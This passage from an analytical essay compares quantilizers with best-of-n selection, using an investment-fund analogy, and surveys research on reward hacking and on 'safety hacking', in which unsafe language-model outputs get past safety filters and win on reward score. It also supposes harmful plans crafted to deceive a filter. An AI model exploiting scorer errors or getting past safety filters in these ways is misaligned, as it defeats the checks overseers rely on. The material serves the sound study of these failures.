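| 3 | 1 in 350 | 10.6 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 8,000,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

A quantilizer that picks from the top eight-millionth is hardly gentle, because it could multiply by eight million the probability of a plan that the proposers almost never write. For α = 1.05, the formula gives a q of about one in 10⁶⁹, and no fund could draw enough plans to find the boundary of that quantile.

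Carey noted that when hidden harm has no upper limit, full optimization can give the best guarantee only if the average payoff of an unfiltered output is infinite, a case he regarded as pathological. This is consistent with the formula, in which q* stays above zero whenever α is above 1. But for a fund with α = 1.05, the distinction has no practical importance, because the best quantilizer would be at least as strict as an argmax over any pool the fund could afford.

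The pathological case may also occur in practice. *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) argues that investors in seed rounds, the earliest funding rounds, should back every credible company. In Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), Othman explains that after a little over five years, returns on winning seed investments follow a distribution with an infinite mean. Othman describes the effect as a higher expected return from making more investments. Strictly, the expected return would be infinite for any number of investments, but the typical average return rises as the number grows.

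Real returns are finite, however. Suppose winning investments have a tail index of 0.9 but can't return more than 1,000 times the money invested. About one winner in 500 then reaches that maximum. As with hits and misses, choosing more strictly than the top 1 in 500 adds no gain and only raises the limit on harm. A designer who knows roughly where payoffs level off therefore has a reason to stop there, which the Pareto formula alone doesn't provide.

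The formula also depends on a good estimate of k. At the best q, the expected payoff is always α times the limit on harm, so if the true k is more than α times the designer's estimate, the guaranteed result becomes a loss. With α = 1.5, underestimating k by a third reduces the guaranteed gain to zero. Estimates of rare failures can be wrong by a factor of ten. If α = 2 and the designer estimates k at 0.01 when it is really 0.1, the chosen q gives an expected payoff of 200 and a limit on harm of 1,000.

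The calculation also treats harm as something profit can offset. If the harm is a ruined water supply, the townspeople may reasonably insist on a fixed limit instead, however large the profits.

### Backing many plans

One reply is that the fund could keep its gentle filter and back many of the plans that pass, so that some are probably runaway successes. Venture capital funds already deal with heavy tails this way.

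A portfolio of 100 random picks from the top 1% does bring back the hits. If one plan in 10,000 is a hit, each pick has a 1% chance of being one, so the portfolio contains one hit on average. If one plan in a million is harmful, the expected number of harmful plans in the portfolio is at most 0.01. A single pick from the top 1 in 10,000 also gives one hit, with the same limit on expected harm, and the portfolio costs 100 times as much to fund.

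It is also less reliable, because 100 picks have only a 63% chance of including at least one hit. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 picks. If the fund needs just one success, it has then accepted three times the possible harm and still has a 5% chance of failing.

With heavy-tailed payoffs, extra picks are more useful. When α = 1.2, backing all of the top ten plans in a pool of 1,000 gives a total expected payoff of about 2,770, compared with 1,760 for the best plan alone. The limit on total expected harm is the same for both, because in the worst case the best plan accounts for all the hidden harm in the pool. A fund with money for ten plans should therefore back all ten rather than only the best one. But this portfolio includes the plan that an argmax filter would choose, so it does not protect against that plan.

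Evidence from venture capital supports broad portfolios, but for a different reason. In Othman's simulations, backing all 1,808 companies equally beat about two thirds of random ten-company portfolios before fees, because ten picks usually missed the biggest winners. In the separate 2019 simulations of ten years of seed investing, fewer than 10% of investors beat the index, even when they had some skill.

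An investor can safely do this because each investment can lose at most the money put into it, but hidden harm has no such limit. The solvent plan does $30 million of damage to a town whether it is the fund's only investment or one of a hundred. When harm grows with the size of the investment, splitting one budget among many plans makes the outcome steadier but doesn't change the expected harm per dollar.

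Some choices also don't allow a portfolio. A company can invest in fifty startups, but it usually can't build fifty chip factories. When parallel attempts are possible, they may be worth the cost. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalls that the US government initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected in 1942 to cost about $100 million. The ranking of the methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

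### Piloting before committing

A better reply is that the fund could try plans on a small scale before paying for them in full. Scherer gives an example from the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and shows whether finishing the design will cost $50 million or $100 million. Four designs in ten are the cheaper kind. With one prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million and the aircraft takes 58 months. Building two at the same time reduces these to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the air force is more likely to find a cheaper design. Scherer adds that building up to three prototypes, one after another, would reduce the expected cost to $80.4 million but take 65.7 months.

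Pilots would help the fund most by revealing hidden harm. Suppose it draws 2,000 plans. On average, ten are forecast to earn over $10 million, and four of those ten are harmful. The fund runs all ten at 1% of full size. If harm scales with size, the four harmful pilots do $1.2 million of damage in total. If the pilots expose 90% of harmful plans, about six sound plans and 0.4 harmful ones remain on average. The fund can then choose the remaining plan with the highest forecast. That forecast averages around $18.6 million, and the plan's chance of harm is roughly 6% instead of 40%. Including the damage from the pilots, expected harm is about $3 million, compared with $12 million without them.

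The pilots lower the harm per hit, which no choice of q could do in the hit-and-miss case. They work by adding information about harm, and they work just as well with an argmax filter, so they are not really a defence of quantilizing.

They can even undo it. Suppose the fund takes its top fifty plans, pilots all of them and commits to the one with the highest profit. If the pilots measure only profit, and measure it accurately, the fund chooses the same plan an argmax filter would have chosen from the full 1,000. The amplification factor rises from 20 back to 1,000, although the fund seems to have been more careful.

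Companies with heavy-tailed payoffs also have a reason to keep each pilot small. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, found that the best way to run experiments depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare, large successes, which even small tests can detect. If the tail is heavy enough, a company should divide its users equally among all its ideas and run many tests of low statistical power, a strategy that *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) calls "lean experimentation".

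That is good advice for finding gains, but small tests often miss rare harms. If a product seriously injures one customer in 1,000, a pilot with 300 customers has a 74% chance of seeing no injuries, and by then the product's profits might already be clearly exceptional. Other harms need time or scale to appear. Solvent may take years to reach a town's wells, and a company can't abuse a monopoly until it has one. A fund that relies on pilots therefore needs to ask, for each kind of harm, whether a small, short trial could have revealed it.

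### Accepting lower returns

The fund could also accept lower returns in exchange for safety. MIRI acknowledges that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces an AI system's benefits as well as its risks. The remaining benefits can still be large. When α = 1.2, an unfiltered plan is worth 6 on average, and a random pick from the top ten of 1,000 is worth 277. That is far below the best plan's 1,760 but 46 times the unfiltered average.

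Whether the sacrifice makes sense depends on how bad the harm is. If profits in the fund's figures are spread evenly within each range, the best of 1,000 plans earns about $18 million on average, and a random pick from the top fifty earns about $2 million.

| | Best of 1,000 | Random pick from the top fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | $18 million | $2.0 million |
| Expected harm, at $30 million per harmful plan | $12 million | $1.2 million |
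| Expected result | $6 million gain | $0.8 million gain |
| Expected result, at $60 million per harmful plan | $6 million loss | $0.4 million loss |

If each harmful plan costs $30 million, someone who counted everyone's gains and losses would prefer the argmax filter. At $60 million, both filters lose money on average, but the argmax filter loses about fifteen times as much. The gentle filter reduces both gains and losses. It is most attractive when nobody knows how harmful the worst plans are, or when a single large loss would be unrecoverable.

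Taylor also suggested a way to give up less. MIRI describes a "targeted-impact" quantilizer that would keep its impact low only within a chosen domain. The fund might divide each plan into a production process and a marketing strategy. It could take the process from a single unfiltered draw, then choose the best of 1,000 marketing strategies for it. Harm from the process alone would stay at its base rate, while the fund kept the gains from better marketing. But the designer must know in advance which part could do harm, and some harms come from the combination. For example, a mildly polluting process would do much more harm if better marketing increased its output a hundredfold.

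### Rivals that take the best

A fund that accepts lower returns may not survive competition with one that doesn't. Suppose two funds draw 1,000 plans each from the same generator, and whichever backs the better plan takes the whole market. If both take their best plan, each wins half the time. A fund that picks at random from its top ten wins only 10% of the time against one that takes its best.

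This figure doesn't depend on how heavy the tail is, because only ranks matter. The cautious fund's kth-best plan beats all the rival's plans only if the k best of the combined 2,000 are all its own, which happens with probability about 1/2ᵏ. Averaging over k from 1 to 10 gives about 10%. Against nine rivals that all take their best plan, the cautious fund wins about 1% of the time.

It could try to catch up by drawing more plans. If it still picked from its top ten, it would need a pool of about 6,600 to win half the time against one rival. Its amplification factor would then be 660, compared with the rival's 1,000. Just matching the rival's expected payoff would take the following pools.

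| Distribution of payoffs | Pool needed | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 6,700 | 670 |
| Exponential | 6,900 | 690 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 8,100 | 810 |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 9,200 | 920 |

So a fund that insists on matching its rivals' returns must give up most of the protection it gained from picking at random. With the heaviest tail in the table, it draws nine times as many plans to lower its limit on harm by 8%.

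When funds compete for one market, the gentle filter also does little for the town if only one fund uses it, but works much better as a rule for all of them. In the fund's figures, if one of two funds takes its best plan and the other picks from its top fifty, the winning plan is harmful about 40% of the time, because it nearly always comes from the less cautious fund. If both pick from their top fifty, this falls to about 8%.

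Making funds pay for the harm they cause would change their incentives only if the harm is large enough. At $30 million per harmful plan, a fund that paid for all the damage would still prefer the argmax filter, with an expected gain of $6 million, compared with $0.8 million for a random pick from the top fifty. At $60 million, both methods would lose money on average, so the fund would stop using them and look for better proposers or a way to detect harm.

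All these advantages assume that the rival can recognize the best plan, and there is little evidence that venture investors can. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared the portfolios of 8,249 investors with random portfolios from the same years, industries and regions. The study lacked company valuations, so it measured success by the size of a startup's next funding round relative to its current one. Real portfolios were no more likely than random ones to achieve very high multiples. Valuations are also poor predictors of extreme success. *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025) sorted more than 6,000 early financings into ten groups by valuation and counted the investments that grew at least tenfold. The most expensive group ranked fifth by that count, and the cheapest ranked sixth. A rival with forecasts no better than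 these would take on the argmax filter's amplification factor and gain almost none of the extreme payoffs.

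## When the best scores come from errors or hide harm

If the forecaster were perfect, the fund's top-ranked plan would be the most profitable one in the pool. But each real score is the plan's true value plus an error, which may be positive or negative. A plan can reach the top because it is good or because the forecaster overestimated it, and the filter treats both cases the same. A larger pool contains more good plans but also more overestimates. Whether the top plan is good or merely overestimated depends mainly on whether extreme quality or extreme error is more common.

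### What the top of the ranking contains

Suppose true profits follow a bell curve with an average of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and the forecast errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation around zero. A very high forecast then usually combines a good plan with a lucky error, because two fairly unusual events are likelier than one extremely unusual one. On average, half of the amount by which a forecast exceeds $100,000 is real. In general, the real share is

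σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

where σ_V and σ_E are the standard deviations of true value and error. The winner from a pool of 1,000 has a forecast of about $192,000 and earns about $146,000, while a perfect forecaster would have found a plan that earns $165,000. Larger pools still help. The winner from a pool of a million earns about $169,000.

Rare but enormous errors have a very different effect. Suppose the forecasts are exact, except that one in 1,000 contains a typo that adds a random amount between $1 million and $100 million. Forecasts for good and bad plans are equally likely to contain one.

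| Pool size | Chance that the pool contains a mistake | Average true profit of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $100,000 |
| 10 | 1% | $130,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | $145,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $124,000 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | $100,000 |

Larger pools help up to about 140 plans. Beyond that, the selected plan is increasingly often the one with the biggest typing mistake, and such a plan is no better on average than one picked at random.

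In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this happens with heavy-tailed errors in general. They calculated the average true value of all outputs that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, this average falls back to the average for unfiltered outputs. If instead the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's does, and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

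A quantilizer also picks at random from the outputs above a threshold, so it has the same weakness when q is small. In the typing-mistake example, a random pick from the top 1% of plans earns about $149,000 on average. A random pick from the top 0.1% earns $100,000, because those are exactly the plans with mistakes. Best-of-1,000 has the same amplification factor as the 0.1% pick but does better, because some of its pools contain no mistakes.

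A heavy tail in true value has the opposite effect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and studies how the measure and the goal correlate among the highest-ranked options. If both parts have Pareto-like tails and the goal's is heavier, the correlation approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. If the discrepancy's tail is heavier, the correlation turns negative, so among the top options, those ranked higher tend to do worse on the goal.

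That is encouraging for a fund whose profits come mostly from a few very large successes. Suppose about two thirds of its forecasts are within a factor of two of the true profit, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If true profits have a tail index of 1.3, like Othman's profitable venture investments, a plan with a forecast of $20 million typically earns about $10.7 million. If the tail index is 2.5, it typically earns about $6 million. Exceptional plans are more common when the index is 1.3, so an exceptional forecast is better evidence of an exceptional plan.

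However, market size limits real profits, while forecasts that extrapolate early growth for ten years may have no such limit. For goals with a maximum and errors with a Pareto-like tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that stricter selection can start to do damage once it keeps only the top fraction of roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. Even with a high correlation of 0.9, that is about the top half. To choose safely from the top 1%, a designer would need a correlation of about 0.99995.

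These results also assume that errors are unrelated to quality. In practice, a bakery's profit may be easy to forecast, while forecasts for speculative schemes are off by millions in both directions. Even if most of those schemes are bad, they can take most of the highest ranks. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n can do worse than random choice in such cases, even when the errors follow bell curves. In one of their simulations, larger pools made the results worse even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

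El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of a simulated recommendation system whose users' tastes drifted toward whatever they had already seen. The measure of user satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, measured satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the algorithm with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any candidate was 56,539.

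### The rise and fall of real quality

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models (scorers trained on preferences between answers). They found no clear evidence of heavy tails, and the scores of ordinary generated text roughly followed a bell curve. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although they doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger pool sometimes gives a worse result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes small reward models trained on the preferences of a better one, which served as the standard of true quality. The small models scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, as the pool grew, the true quality of the chosen answer rose and then fell, while its score from the small model kept rising.

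Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern when they checked answers for correctness. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to one problem first out of 1,000, and a short, correct answer to another problem 976th.

Gui and colleagues found that such failures are uncommon. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. For three of those reward models, choosing the higher-scoring of just two programs was worse than picking one at random, and with 32 programs accuracy was 8 to 17 percentage points lower.

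Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how bell-curve scores can produce a rise and fall when every answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. In a small pool, this depends mostly on which group has the higher average score, but in a large pool it depends on which group's scores are more spread out. If correct answers have the higher average and incorrect ones the wider spread, the incorrect ones catch up at a pool size of roughly

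n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

where μ_c and σ_c are the average and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those of incorrect ones. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, the turning point is around 260 draws. If theirs is 1.2, it is around 270,000. In tests of several leading reward models, Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had higher average scores but that incorrect ones often varied more.

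### A safety filter followed by an argmax

The fund could try to remove harmful plans before ranking the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze systems that do this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. Such a system draws N outputs, rejects those that a safety filter classifies as unsafe, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward score. The filter is a trained model, so it lets some unsafe outputs through. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns one of these.

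For any score t, let a(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. If the pool contains no such safe output and at least one such unsafe output, the unsafe one wins. The chance of an unsafe winner is therefore at least

(1 − a(t))ᴺ − (1 − a(t) − b(t))ᴺ

Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe output can. If t is the highest possible safe score, a(t) is zero and the bound becomes 1 − 0.99ᴺ. The chance of an unsafe winner is then at least 0.63 for a pool of 100 and 0.99 for a pool of 500. These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment.

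Unsafe outputs can come to dominate selection even if some safe outputs score higher than some unsafe ones. Wachi and colleagues prove that an unsafe winner becomes certain as N grows if some threshold t, which can rise with N, meets two conditions. The expected number of safe outputs scoring above t, N·a(t), must shrink to zero, and the expected number of unsafe ones, N·b(t), must grow without limit. This happens when the reward scores of unsafe outputs that pass the filter have a sufficiently heavier tail than those of safe outputs. A more accurate filter only delays the problem. If one draw in 10,000 is unsafe and passes the filter, and such draws always outscore the safe ones, a pool of 30,000 draws returns an unsafe output 95% of the time.

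Wachi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 39% of draws were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The errors in the reward score were five times as spread out for the unsafe outputs that passed as for the safe ones. The share of returned outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws. When both groups had the same spread of errors, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 draws.

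They then tested real language models on 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 256 answers to each, and a safety model called Llama Guard filtered them. A reward model called Beaver ranked the answers that passed, and a separate classifier judged which answers were unsafe. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept everything else the same. The table shows the results for requests where at least one answer passed the filter.

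| | One draw | 256 draws, Beaver | 256 draws, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned answer was unsafe | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe answer had passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows don't add up to the first because of rounding. With more draws, the system nearly always had a safe answer available, but Beaver often scored an unsafe one higher. The effect is much weaker than in the simulation, and it reversed with Skywork. A designer who knew only how often the safety filter made mistakes could not have predicted whether the rate would rise or fall.

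### Smaller pools

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n falls short of a good alternative, and the shortfall grows at least as fast as the square root of the pool size. In those cases, cutting the pool to a quarter of its size halves the minimum shortfall. Wahi points out that a small pool is also less likely to contain a rare output that exploits the scorer.

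A designer still has to choose the size of the pool. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, which finds the point where further draws stop improving true quality. It needs true scores for a sample of outputs, which the fund might get from past businesses or expert reviews. The paper argues that true quality can have at most one peak as the pool grows, which would make the peak easy to find. Gui and colleagues are more cautious. They guarantee a single peak if outputs improve up to some percentile of the ranking and get worse above it, but a more irregular ranking can produce several peaks.

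Gui and colleagues used half of their data to decide where to limit the pool and the other half to test the limit. The limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the six combinations with a bad top eighth, and by less than 1 point across all 65 combinations. Yano and colleagues estimate a stopping point from the scores, without using the correct answers. Their method improved accuracy where large pools had lowered it, but not elsewhere. It assumes that the group of answers with the higher average score is the correct one.

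None of these methods can rule out errors too rare to appear in the sample. We can learn little about a pool of 10,000 answers from a test with 32 answers per question. A fund with heavy-tailed payoffs gains the most from a large pool, so it also loses the most by shrinking it.

### Lower scores for unfamiliar outputs

A scorer is more likely to be wrong about outputs unlike those it learned from, so a designer can lower the scores of unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues call their version of this "caution". They train a second network to predict part of the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts less accurately for unfamiliar answers, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward score, then picks the answer with the highest result. The table shows accuracy with 512 answers per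 problem.

| Benchmark | Reward score alone | Reward score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The second network learned only from answers to GSM8K problems, but it also helped on the other two benchmarks, which are harder. On those, the system did best when it chose the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model. That strategy is reasonable for problems where the typical answer is often right, but much less suitable for a fund looking for runaway successes, which make up 0.3% of plans and may well look strange. The penalty would also miss a badly mistaken forecast for a plan that looks ordinary.

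### Limits on how far selection can move the output

Another remedy limits how much the returned outputs can differ from what the generator normally writes. A limit on average KL divergence is not enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have a heavy tail, a rule can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence and without improving true value. For example, suppose errors have a Pareto tail with an index of 2, and one output in 100 million has an error above 10,000. A rule that returns one of these outputs 1% of the time and an ordinary draw otherwise raises the average score by about 200. Its divergence is 0.13 nats, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100.

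Best-of-n with a fixed n can't do this, because it makes those outputs at most n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that limiting n prevents the severe form of this failure for a broad class of scores. The class includes some scores with heavier-than-exponential tails, but not those with Pareto tails.

Wachi and colleagues propose a stricter way to choose among outputs that have passed a safety filter. It cuts off extreme reward scores and then picks at random, with a limit on how much it can favor higher scores. In their simulation, an output could be at most five times as likely to be picked as it normally would be among those that passed. The share of unsafe results stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every pool size, whereas it reached 99.96% with best-of-n. When the limit was much looser, the proposed method's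 share rose to 15%.

The method can also reduce the benefit of a good scorer. With Skywork as the scorer and 256 draws, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the argmax filter. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier method by Huang and colleagues as too conservative, because it restrains unusual answers whether they are good or bad.

A simpler option is soft best-of-n, which picks at random from the pool but favors candidates with higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested it with a scorer that was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more draws, a well-tuned version achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a smaller gain in robot control with 75 candidates, and no single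 setting was best for both safety and task performance under every type of scorer error.

### Skipping the top of the ranking

If the worst errors are concentrated in the plans with the highest forecasts, the fund could skip those plans. In the typing-mistake example, it could draw 1,000 plans, discard the top ten and back the eleventh. A pool almost never contains more than ten mistakes, so the chosen plan would earn about $147,000 on average, compared with $124,000 for the top-ranked one.

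A designer who knew exactly how true values and errors were distributed could calculate the best rank and always choose it, instead of picking at random. But small misjudgments about the tails of those distributions can greatly change which rank is best. Skipping the top plans also loses a lot of value when payoffs are convex. In the fund's original figures, a pool of 1,000 plans contains about three runaway successes, which would nearly always be among the ten discarded.

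### Scorers that cannot be fooled

The best protection against errors is a scorer that makes none. A proof-checking program comes close because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. With such a scorer, extra attempts can only help. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, the chance of finding no proof is 5% after 1,000 attempts and 0.25% after 2,000. Yano and colleagues show that failures typically decline much more slowly with an imperfect scorer, even one that improves as the pool grows. When Wachi and colleagues removed the safety filter's false acceptances from their simulation, the system returned no unsafe outputs at any pool size.

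But an exact scorer can miss errors in anything it doesn't check. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if someone stated the problem incorrectly. Software tests usually cover only some of the possible inputs, and AlphaEvolve exploited numerical errors in scorers meant to measure mathematical quantities. For some questions, such as whether a business will earn $12 million, no one has an exact scorer.

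### Harm that an accurate score still hides

The solvent plan's forecast may be right, so correcting errors in the scores would not rule out the plan. To limit this kind of harm, the fund has to lower the amplification factor or get information about the harm. The table assumes accurate forecasts and uses the fund's original figures, in which 0.2% of plans each do $30 million of damage.

| Selection rule | Amplification factor | Expected hidden harm |
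|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | $12 million |
| Best of 1,000, with a penalty for unfamiliar plans | up to 1,000 | $12 million if harmful plans look as familiar as the successes |
| Best of 100 | 100 | $4.7 million |
| Random pick from the top ten of 1,000 | 100 | $6 million |
| Eleventh-best of 1,000 | about 125 | $0.2 million |
| Weighted random pick with a fivefold limit | 5 | at most $0.3 million |

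Smaller pools and strict limits on amplification therefore protect against hidden harm as well as scorer errors. Pessimistic scoring helps only if harmful plans look unfamiliar, and a more accurate profit forecast doesn't help at all. Skipping the top-scoring plans works well here because all the harmful plans are in the top 0.5%. If they were near the 99th percentile instead, backing the eleventh-best plan could make them about 125 times as common. The fivefold limit is safe mostly because it gives up nearly everything the fund wanted, leaving at most a 1.5% chance of a runaway success.

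A safety filter can reduce harm without giving up the successes, but its value depends on the scores of the harmful plans it misses. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful plans and never rejects a good one. The missed plans might have forecasts like those of the runaway successes, or they might outscore everything else, perhaps because the skill needed to design a plan that deceives the filter also helps in designing one that makes money.

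| Pool size | Expected harm if missed plans score like the successes | Expected harm if missed plans outscore everything |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.5 million | $0.6 million |
| 1,000 | $1.8 million | $5.4 million |
| 10,000 | $1.9 million | $26 million |

If the harmful plans that the safety filter misses outscore all the others, a fund that moved from 100 proposers to 10,000 would raise its expected harm more than fortyfold, even though the filter would be as accurate as before.
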